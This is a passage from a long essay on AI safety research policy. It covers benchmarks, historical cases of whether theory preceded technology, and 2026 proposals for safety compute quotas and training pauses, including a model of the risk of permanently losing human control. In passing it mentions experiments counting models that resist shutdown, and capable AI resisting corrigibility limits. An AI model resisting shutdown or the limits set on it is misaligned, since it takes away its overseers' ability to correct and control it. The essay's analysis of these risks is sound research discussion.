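The questions of intelligence and safety differ less sharply than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Researchers had no agreed test of intelligence in 1987 either, so they used word counts and picture labels instead. Experimenters already do something similar for safety when they count how often models resist being shut down. Lotfi and colleagues reply that decades of use gave people reason to trust capability scores as a guide to real progress, and that nobody has yet shown that alignment scores deserve the same trust. They are right, and a misleading score can do far more damage in safety than in speech recognition.

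Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but change the institutions around them. Conferences could rank papers separately by novelty and by performance, and accept the best from each list. A paper that scores 10 for novelty and 4 for performance has a lower average than one that scores 8 for both, but it would be accepted for its novelty. Organisers could draw lots among papers of similar quality, and treat sharp disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a paper may be worth reading. Funders could support unusual work for a long but limited time, then assess the results. Lotfi and colleagues also want more research on benchmarks themselves, and credit for careful reviewing.

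They concede that no one can tell a neglected idea that will prove valuable from one that deserves to be ignored, and that no one can observe the discoveries that never happened. They compare the case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. Conservationists, however, have a list of species to work from, and no such list exists for lost ideas. All their main examples eventually succeeded, and some were published without special protection. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing images, was accepted despite one reviewer's doubts and became one of the most cited in the field. These examples are better evidence that benchmarks delay good ideas than that they stop them permanently.

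The remedies would probably help unconventional technical ideas more than conceptual research. A conference can set aside places for novel algorithms and still have nobody qualified to review an argument about moral status. Lotfi and colleagues say that the new questions need philosophers and political scientists, but machine learning conference organisers would have to find them and trust their judgement.

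### In defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly every complaint about them, including that they narrow research and favour large companies. He still finds their success remarkable, saying that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised researchers to set the test data aside and use them only once. Researchers instead put the data on the internet and competed over them for years, which ought to have produced models that were good at the test and little else.

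Model rankings have carried over from one dataset to another. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, mostly did better on ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the important designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracy figures did not carry over. A benchmark can therefore show which of two methods is better without showing how well either will do on other data.

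This is a serious answer to the charge that benchmark progress was an illusion, but not to Lotfi and colleagues' complaint about methods that never reached the ranking. Hardt also doubts that rankings will remain as stable as they were, since some language models will have been trained on more test-like questions than others. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before the test.

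Another difficulty is that when models are ranked by their average place across several tasks, adding weak models can change which strong model wins. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. Then two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average place is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B wins although neither model has changed. An overall alignment score that combined honesty, helpfulness and caution in this way would have the same weakness.

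The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, makes the broader claim that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields where people systematically used shared tasks with public data and automatic scoring. In later work he credits the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition, because it lets anyone build on a rival's result straight away. Recht, who had compared machine learning to alchemy, answered that researchers in such a field focus on goals they can approach in small, measurable steps and ignore other goals.

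Donoho's pattern may arise because shared tasks cause success, or because people set them up mainly where success is already within reach. Probably both happen. In 2017 social scientists ran a contest to predict how the lives of children in a long-running American study would turn out. Koch and Peterson report that the machine learning models of the time couldn't overcome the sparse data. Protein structure was a better subject. Biologists had run a prediction contest for years when DeepMind entered and effectively solved the task, though this brought them no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

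### From neglected techniques to neglected questions

Neural networks were a neglected technique, but people already agreed on what a program that labels pictures should do. Once the hardware was good enough, the ImageNet contest could show which technique did it best. Neglected conceptual questions, such as what alignment consists in, have no comparable test. Someone may work on that question for twenty years, be right, and still have no way to convince colleagues who disagree.

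The episode still lends some support to the case for conceptual research. Competent people ignored a valuable line of work for years, for reasons that looked sensible at the time, and a little long-term funding helped keep it going. But AlexNet came 43 years after Minsky and Papert's book, and the delay harmed hardly anyone. Researchers might have only five years to answer a time-sensitive question.

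The founders' dispute over the nature of intelligence is a closer precedent, because researchers cared a great deal about that conceptual question. They never answered it, but they found tasks that were worth doing whatever intelligence is, and AI advanced. Someone who wants to build first can reasonably expect similar progress on parts of the alignment problem, with engineers removing one measurable fault after another while the definition of alignment stays in dispute.

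Replacing a question with a substitute task requires a task that is useful in its own right, and some questions don't seem to have one. For example, a company could score its models on how consistently they deny having feelings, and train them to a perfect score, without learning anything about whether they have feelings.

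## Whether understanding came first in other technologies

LeCun based his claim that invention comes before theory on the history of engineering. In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers tried to test claims of this kind by tracing successful technologies back to the research behind them and noting how much of that research had begun with an application in mind. Their answers ranged from about 30% to nearly all of it.

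### Counting backwards from success

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology research between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what the money had produced. According to *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a torpedo and a howitzer. They looked for what was new in each system compared with the equipment it replaced. They traced each new idea to its originator by asking the designers where it had come from, then asking the people the designers named, and so on. They counted each new idea, together with the work of trying it out, as one event. The teams documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search might have found two or three times as many.

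They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Chalmers Sherwin, who supervised the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, reported in 1967 that only 0.3% came from undirected science, which would be about two of the 710 events. Research counted as undirected if it wasn't clearly part of a programme run by an agency with a practical mission. Recent science, directed or not, had shown engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something in only two cases: solid-state devices such as the transistor, and the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained why something engineers already used behaved as it did, and the engineers then improved it. This is close to what LeCun would expect.

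The National Science Foundation had reason to want a second count, because it pays for much research with no application in view. It commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from a research institute in Illinois. Separate teams traced the histories of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memories) and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). Some of the histories began in the 1850s, and the one for ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the key events were "non-mission" research, done to gain knowledge without special regard for its use. Another 20% were research for a particular purpose, and 10% were development.

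Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, published a similar count for medicine in *Science* in 1976. They asked physicians to vote for the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs since about 1945. The winners included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of some 140 consultants, Comroe and Dripps then went through about 4,000 publications of any age and picked 529 key articles. In 41% of these, the researchers showed no interest in any disease at the time. About 62% described basic research, meaning research into how living things or drugs work, whether or not the researchers had a patient in mind.

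### Why the counts disagree

The Hindsight teams mostly looked back no further than 1945, or 1935 for science. Ideas from directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some ideas from undirected research took 20 years or more, so the cut-off excluded many of these slower ideas. In the five histories traced for the National Science Foundation, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

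The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the cut-off matters. Suppose an innovation has 100 key events, divided as in TRACES into 70 non-mission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development events. About 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened by 20 years before the innovation. Someone who looked back only 20 years would therefore find 21 non-mission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and, if all the development fell within that period, 10 development events. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 48%. That is a large drop, but 48% is still far above 0.3%, so the time window can't be the whole explanation.

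Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the teams counted. The Hindsight teams recorded only what was new in a weapon, which left out everything it shared with its predecessor, including most of the physics behind it. They also gave every event the same weight, so welding aluminium for a howitzer counted as much as the transistor. They argued that a transistor would have done little for a missile's computer if the other parts were still large and heavy. This is true of one missile, but the transistor also changed thousands of other products.

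The Hindsight and Illinois teams also classified motives differently. Suppose a physicist studies crystals out of curiosity, with money from a navy programme on radio equipment. The Hindsight teams would probably have called the work directed because of the programme, while the Illinois teams could have called it non-mission because of the physicist's curiosity. Each Illinois team also classified its own events, using less detailed rules than the Hindsight teams had.

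The results could suit the people who paid for them without anyone cheating, since a defence department will naturally ask what its own programmes added to its weapons and a science foundation will ask where the underlying knowledge came from. Sherwin and Isenson said plainly that their result didn't call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought that such science usually reaches engineers in compressed form, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses.

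Comroe and Dripps's figures depend heavily on their choice of key articles. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to apply a more repeatable method to advances in newborn care, and classed at most about a fifth of the underlying research as basic. They changed both the field and the method, so this doesn't refute the original figure, but an estimate that varies this much between studies is a weak basis for dividing a budget.

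All three counts also start from successful innovations. Suppose 1,000 undirected projects contributed 70 key events to a set of innovations, and 100 directed projects contributed 20 (invented figures). Undirected research would account for most of the events, but a directed project would have been almost three times as likely to contribute one. A funder choosing the next project would need to know how many projects of each kind contributed nothing, and the researchers didn't count those.

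The figures are even weaker evidence about conceptual research on AI. Chemists could test crystal chemistry, even if it may have had no application in view. The Hindsight teams did find, however, that developers of at least three systems, including the Lance missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, had given false assurances at the start that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events that the teams traced for Lance happened after development had begun. The figure was 60% for Minuteman II, where the teams don't mention such an assurance. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed the false assurances to designers who extrapolated too optimistically from experience.

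A missile programme can recover from this kind of mistake, because the engineers find the gap and delay the missile until they have filled it. For a time-sensitive question, it matters more whether people have the concept they need before they take a step they can't undo. The answer differs for steam power, flight, the atomic bomb and genetic engineering.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed it into thermodynamics around 1850. Engineers had greatly improved the engine before Carnot's theory. John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by changing one part at a time on an experimental engine, and James Watt saved far more fuel with a separate condenser,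 which he patented in 1769.

Watt did have some theory. He had noticed that a little steam could heat a surprisingly large amount of cold water, and his friend Joseph Black explained that this was due to latent heat, the heat that turns water into steam without making it hotter. But latent heat was a modest concept that anyone could check with a kettle and a thermometer.

Thermodynamics could have told the early builders how much they were wasting. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

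1 − T<sub>cold</sub> / T<sub>hot</sub>,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and condenses it at 30 °C (303 K) can't convert more than 19% of the heat. With steam at 180 °C (453 K), which means a pressure of about ten atmospheres, the limit rises to 33%. Builders such as Richard Trevithick went over to high pressure around 1800 without knowing this formula, and their boilers sometimes burst.

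The formula would not have prevented the explosions, because it doesn't predict when an iron plate will tear. In the United States, the Commissioner of Patents counted about 230 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed about 2,500 people. In 1830 the Treasury funded the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its members deliberately burst small boilers, tested a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen, and measured how iron weakens as it heats up. They had published their main results by 1837, well before Clausius and Thomson's work, but Congress didn't pass an effective inspection law until 1852.

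The history of steam therefore supports LeCun on invention, since people built useful engines for more than a century without the theory. Making the engines safe required specific facts about iron and water, which researchers found within a few years of being paid to look for them. They could have looked earlier, and lawmakers could have acted sooner. Society could survive the delay only because, after each explosion, people were still able to inspect the wreckage and build a stronger boiler.

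### Powered flight

The Wright brothers had more theory than Newcomen, and some of it was wrong. Designers estimated the lift of a wing with a formula that can be written as

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the wing's area, V is its speed, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. The usual value of k, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, was 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles per hour, with C = 0.5 (a convenient round figure), the formula gives a lift of about 470 pounds. The gliders that the Wrights flew in 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than they had calculated. They worked out from their own trials that k was nearer 0.0033, which cuts the lift in the example to about 310 pounds.

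In late 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wing shapes. They used the measurements to design their 1902 glider, which flew well, and they added an engine in 1903. They had almost no propeller theory to draw on, so they worked one out by treating each blade as a wing moving in a circle. At the same time, Martin Kutta, Nikolai Joukowsky and Ludwig Prandtl were developing the mathematical theory of why wings lift, but designers couldn't use it until years after the first flight.

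The Wrights' most important idea was that a pilot should balance an aeroplane continuously, as a cyclist balances a bicycle, by twisting the wings. Many of their rivals wanted a machine that would keep itself level. The Wrights' work on control was partly conceptual, since they had to decide what problem a flying machine needed to solve. They tested the idea on a kite in 1899, before trying it with a pilot aboard.

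Any flight could kill the pilot. Otto Lilienthal, whose measurements the Wrights had studied, died in a glider crash in 1896. The brothers reduced the risk by practising low over sand, but nobody could remove it, and later designers kept learning from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Their engineers knew about metal fatigue and had tested a section of the cabin for it. The test was misleading because they had previously subjected the same section to unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started. Investigators found the fault by repeatedly pressurising a whole fuselage in a tank of water, and manufacturers everywhere could use the result.

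### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to fuse nearby nuclei too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere, leaving nobody to study what had gone wrong.

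Hans Bethe soon concluded that a nuclear bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and physicists at Los Alamos checked the question further before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would radiate energy away. For example, if the reactions supply 10 units of energy while the air radiates 16, the air cools and the reactions die out.

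Nobody had measured the reaction rates at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed rates as high as they thought theoretically possible. They found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They needed only a limit that held under pessimistic assumptions, not an accurate prediction. Even so, they concluded that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable.

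A later test shows why such caution was reasonable. In March 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. The force was 15 million tons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The laboratory's estimate was too low by a factor of two and a half, despite nine more years of experience. The ignition calculation was less vulnerable to this kind of error because it used upper limits instead of best estimates, but it could still have left out a process that nobody had thought of.

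Before the war ended, scientists on the bomb project also considered the much broader question of how the bomb should be used and controlled, which no calculation could settle. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago under James Franck cautioned that using the bomb on Japan without warning could start an arms race, and discussed what international control would require. The government went ahead with the bombing. The committee's forecast of an arms race was largely right, but it had little effect.

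### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

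About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Nobody knew how an animal gene would behave in a bacterium, so they couldn't calculate the danger as the bomb physicists had done. They ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each rank with precautions. For the riskier ones, they wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could survive only under special laboratory conditions. They wanted a few experiments postponed. The National Institutes of Health turned these proposals into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

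The biologists therefore went ahead without an answer to Berg's critics. They had a way to make an escape less likely to be permanent, so they could get the answer by experiment. Arranging this took a pause of about seven months. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the whole episode unnecessary. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody could have shown that in 1974, and the delay was short.

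The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, which kept the meeting to questions that molecular biologists could hope to settle in four days. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two baby girls, and he was widely condemned. Ethicists had by then discussed the subject for more than 40 years without producing rules that could stop him.

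### Narrow questions and near deadlines

In both cases where a single accident might have spread without limit, the people building the technology raised the danger themselves and dealt with it before going ahead. This took them about four years or less, and they mostly used concepts they already had. Teller's question was narrow enough to reduce to a comparison of two rates, and Berg's critics asked about particular genes in a particular bacterium. Neither group had started decades earlier or waited for a complete theory.

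This favours conceptual work on specific decisions that companies are about to make, such as what evidence would justify trusting an automated researcher. It gives less support to foundational research that isn't tied to a particular decision. Defenders of that research can answer that the bomb physicists were so quick only because others had spent decades working out quantum mechanics and the theory of radiation. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. In 1900, nobody could have answered Teller's question in three years, and perhaps nobody would even have understood it.

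The ignition question was hardly conceptual by the definition used here, since physicists agreed on what ignition meant and could check each other's mathematics. People don't agree in the same way on what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned. Researchers can sometimes assume the worst, as the physicists did, for example by showing that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. That argument stops working once the system is strong enough, and researchers again have to ask what it is trying to do.

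The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, gained time by using weakened bacteria, which made a mistake easier to reverse. Corrigibility research by Soares and colleagues has a similar purpose, but a capable AI system, unlike a weakened bacterium, might resist the limits people put on it.

The broad questions fared worse in these histories. The Franck committee asked one in time but couldn't change the decision, and the organisers at Asilomar set theirs aside. Early work on broad questions may be useless, or a few weeks in 1945 may have been far too late to begin it. Two cases are too few to tell which.

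### How little four cases can show

None of the four technologies destroyed civilisation, but that is weak evidence that the next one won't. If each had carried a 10% chance of doing so, there would still have been a 66% chance (0.9<sup>4</sup>) that none did. With a 30% chance each, it would have been 24%. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because people can look back only on technologies they survived.

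The cases are also not a representative sample. Historians remember Teller's question because the stakes were so high and Asilomar because the pause was so unusual, but they have less reason to remember a danger that nobody thought of in time. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as refrigerants that were safe to use in a kitchen. Nobody knew for more than 40 years that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in 1974. Governments agreed to phase them out from 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. A fair comparison would need more cases like this one, and also early theoretical studies of imaginary machines that never became useful.

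Most of the failures in these histories were also recoverable. Boilers, airliners and refrigerants did serious damage, and people then changed the designs. If advanced AI fails in the same way, building first and correcting the faults will probably work again, though with some deaths. The argument for early conceptual research depends on AI failing in a way that people can't correct. Of the four technologies, only the bomb came close to posing such a threat, and its physicists had three years, a mature science and a question they could express as an equation.

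## What moving effort would gain and cost

Several recent proposals would have AI companies move resources into safety research, or slow down so that safety research can catch up. The proposals don't specify which methods safety researchers should use, so how much conceptual researchers gained would depend on companies and funders. Some proposals would also provide computing power, which people who mostly think and argue may not need.

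### Quotas and speed limits

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The little that companies have published since then suggests they are far below that share. Using best-effort labels, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, though this is a share of computing power, not of a budget. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research.

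*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann and more than 100 other contributors (2026), calls for investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Its priorities are technical, such as harder tests of models' hacking abilities and training data without dangerous material. A quota for safety research as a whole could still help conceptual research indirectly. If a third of AI research went to safety, and conceptual work kept its current 1.6% share of safety papers at the main conferences, it would make up about 0.5% of all AI research instead of 0.07%. However, the quota wouldn't guarantee that conceptual work kept its 1.6% share.

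*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used it all for capabilities, and rise once the rules worked. Companies could also donate their safety share to safety nonprofits.

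Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so they would check that companies published the results and most of the code. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project also considers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. It thinks this would be the best rule if regulators could apply it well, but admits that it might not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research.

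In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time for alignment research rather than a quota for it. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about later dangers from the weaker models of the time, but he writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

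Amodei would use a slowdown for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to give the public more time to decide how to use AI. His argument for slowing down is mainly about building and measuring, though alignment includes conceptual questions. His reason for waiting until now to slow down applies only to experiments. Someone working out which AI systems have moral status could also have used extra time well in 2023.

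In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development but proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but he thinks it will take many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

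### Who gives up the computing power

Extra computing power for safety research has to come from either capability research or customers. The economist Li Gan built a model to compare the two. It follows one company from when AI automates coding to when AI outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months. Normally, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

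The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the danger is

(h + k × v) × e<sup>−S</sup>,

where v is the speed at which capability rises, h is the danger of each month spent at the current level, k is the danger of each step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from then on. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

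Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%),

where s is safety's share of the computing power. The first half stands for what a company learns without setting any aside, for example by studying models it has already released. Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Moving effort from serving customers to safety work reduces service but leaves capability advancing on schedule. Taking the effort from capability research instead slows those advances. Halving capability research, for example, would stretch the 18 months to about 22. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous one. In Gan's main case the extra learning matters more, so moving a percentage point of effort from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than moving one from serving customers.

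But delay also hurts customers, because once the company has finished its final system, it no longer needs capability research and could give them 95% of its computing power instead of 45%. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the total. The reverse is true if they would end up with less, perhaps because machines built for training don't suit their needs.

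Gan then supposes that the company can cut customers' total service over the 18 months by 11.5%. If the company divides its computing power the same way throughout, it can raise safety's share to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the company puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at first and less later, because what it learns early reduces all later danger. The table gives the lowest probabilities Gan found when the shares could change over time.

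| Service that customers give up | Only customers pay | Capability research may pay too; customers can use what it later frees | Capability research may pay too; customers can't use what it later frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

These figures all start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, which the AI Futures Project used as an illustration. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the chance falls to 14%. This is the same result as the fall from 75% to 51%, because total danger H drops by about 49% in both cases.

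The size of the drop depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had guessed that good regulation could achieve 40%, and Gan chose to treat that regulation as a year's pause. If people learned nothing from safety research, moving computing power into it from capability research would increase the danger, because the company would only spend longer at each dangerous level. In a version where danger continues after the final system is finished, keeping safety's share at about 15% still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

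The advice about where to take computing power from also depends on how it is divided at the start. If capability research starts with more than 64%, taking from it sacrifices less than taking from customers, regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be above or below 64%.

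The model does not treat conceptual research separately, but one variation approximates it by assuming that nine-tenths of safety learning, instead of half, needs no computing power of its own. Doubling safety's share then speeds up learning by only 4%, and the threshold for customers' share of computing power rises from 63.5% to 116%. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, slowing capability research always requires the smaller sacrifice. On these assumptions, people who expect safety to depend mainly on thinking should prioritize more time over more computing power.

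### Getting people to change subject

Conceptual research also needs people, and it is expensive to get established scientists to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH set aside money for particular topics. Each call for proposals offered roughly $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work. From scientists' decisions about whether to apply, he inferred how much money would compensate them for changing direction.

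*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's research would cost roughly $4 million, well above any of the NIH's common grants. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small change of direction would require four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Money also mattered much less than familiarity with the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

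To test whether the grants changed scientists' work, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

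Changing subject may require a biomedical scientist to retrain staff and buy equipment, so a philosopher could probably do it for much less than $4 million. Recruiting newcomers should be even cheaper. At the invented salary of $150,000 a year used earlier, $4 million would pay for about 27 years of work, or five people for a little over five years each. But newcomers would need experienced supervisors, and the field has few. Myers's findings also suggest looking first for people whose work is already close, such as philosophers of mind for questions about moral status and logicians for agent foundations.

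Finding the people looks harder than finding the money. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, 1% of a year's spending would pay about 1,500 conceptual researchers at the same salary, and there are probably fewer good ones than that.

The length of a grant may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a nationally representative sample of academic researchers. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not the other researchers, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Although the grants were hypothetical, the results suggest that a young conceptual researcher needs job security as well as a five-year project. A funder could provide both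 more easily than it could bring about the conference reforms that Lotfi and colleagues want.

### More people, more time or more computing power

Even if the steps in conceptual work must be done in order, extra people can make each step less likely to fail. Suppose a question takes several steps, and each attempt at a step takes two years. Each research group has an even chance of succeeding in an attempt, and if every group fails, they all try again. Groups work independently and share their results. The table shows the chance of finishing under these invented conditions.

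| | Six years available | Eight years available |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, one group | 13% | 31% |
| Three steps, three groups | 67% | 92% |
| Four steps, one group | 0% | 6% |
| Four steps, three groups | 0% | 59% |

Adding groups helps a great deal when there is just enough time, but no number of groups can finish four steps in six years. Two extra years, the most Amodei mentions, make four steps possible, though a single group would still probably fail. Adding both groups and time therefore helps more than adding either alone. If real groups shared a misconception, adding more of them would help less than the table suggests.

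Extra computing power changes these figures only if AI systems can do some of the steps. If they halved the time for each step, a single group would have a 34% chance of finishing four steps in six years, compared with no chance before. That is a better chance than the group would have with two more years and no AI help. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked judgement, and a larger budget wouldn't have fixed that.

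### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives a small test of how they would use extra time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. That condition does not show what research, if any, OpenAI did during the pause.

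According to Lifland, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks and agreed to try a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. He points out that other research continued during the six weeks. In his group's forecasting model, the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The waiting periods would have a larger effect. Lifland's model predicts that if a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges.

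The shorter wait would add about 4% to the length of the two-year step in the example above, and the longer one would add 15% to 21%. Engineers could repair a safeguard in a few weeks, and a small group might settle a narrow question, such as what evidence a company needs before it restarts training. Neither wait would make much difference to a theory that takes a decade to work out.

The four uses that Amodei listed are the clearest public statement from a developer of what the time is for, but they are broad. A company could make its next pause more informative by publishing the questions it wants answered before training resumes, then reporting which ones its researchers answered and how.

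### Slower benefits

Slowing capability research would also delay its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay could lead to a great many deaths. Gan's model puts a price on lost service to customers, which is a poor measure of lost lives.

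A narrower limit might sacrifice fewer benefits. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that broad limits hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. It proposes mainly restricting AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful uses. The think tank IFP would wait until automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, then encourage companies to move resources into new applications or into making automated AI research safer.

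Hiring conceptual researchers hardly raises this problem. A few hundred philosophers and mathematicians could change subject without delaying any medicines, whereas a cut in capability research large enough to give them two more years could delay many. This is a good reason to try hiring first, even though, judging by the table, it probably won't be enough for the questions that take longest to answer.

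### Rivals who don't slow down

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. Gan therefore allows no more than 12 months of delay, and none of the policies in the table above would cause more than about five. If that estimate is right, America could shift computing power on this scale without losing its lead.

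The "many years" that Lifland wants would require an agreement with China. In the first reactions to Amodei's September essay, President Trump refused to slow down and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei has since praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than a shared limit on the pace of AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the more hopeful point that advanced AI depends on a very specific chip supply chain, which would help governments enforce an agreement if they wanted one.

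Competition also affects the companies that call for restraint. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but says a leading company can lead others to adopt better safety practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this benefit doesn't justify the speedup if even the best company's practices are far from adequate.

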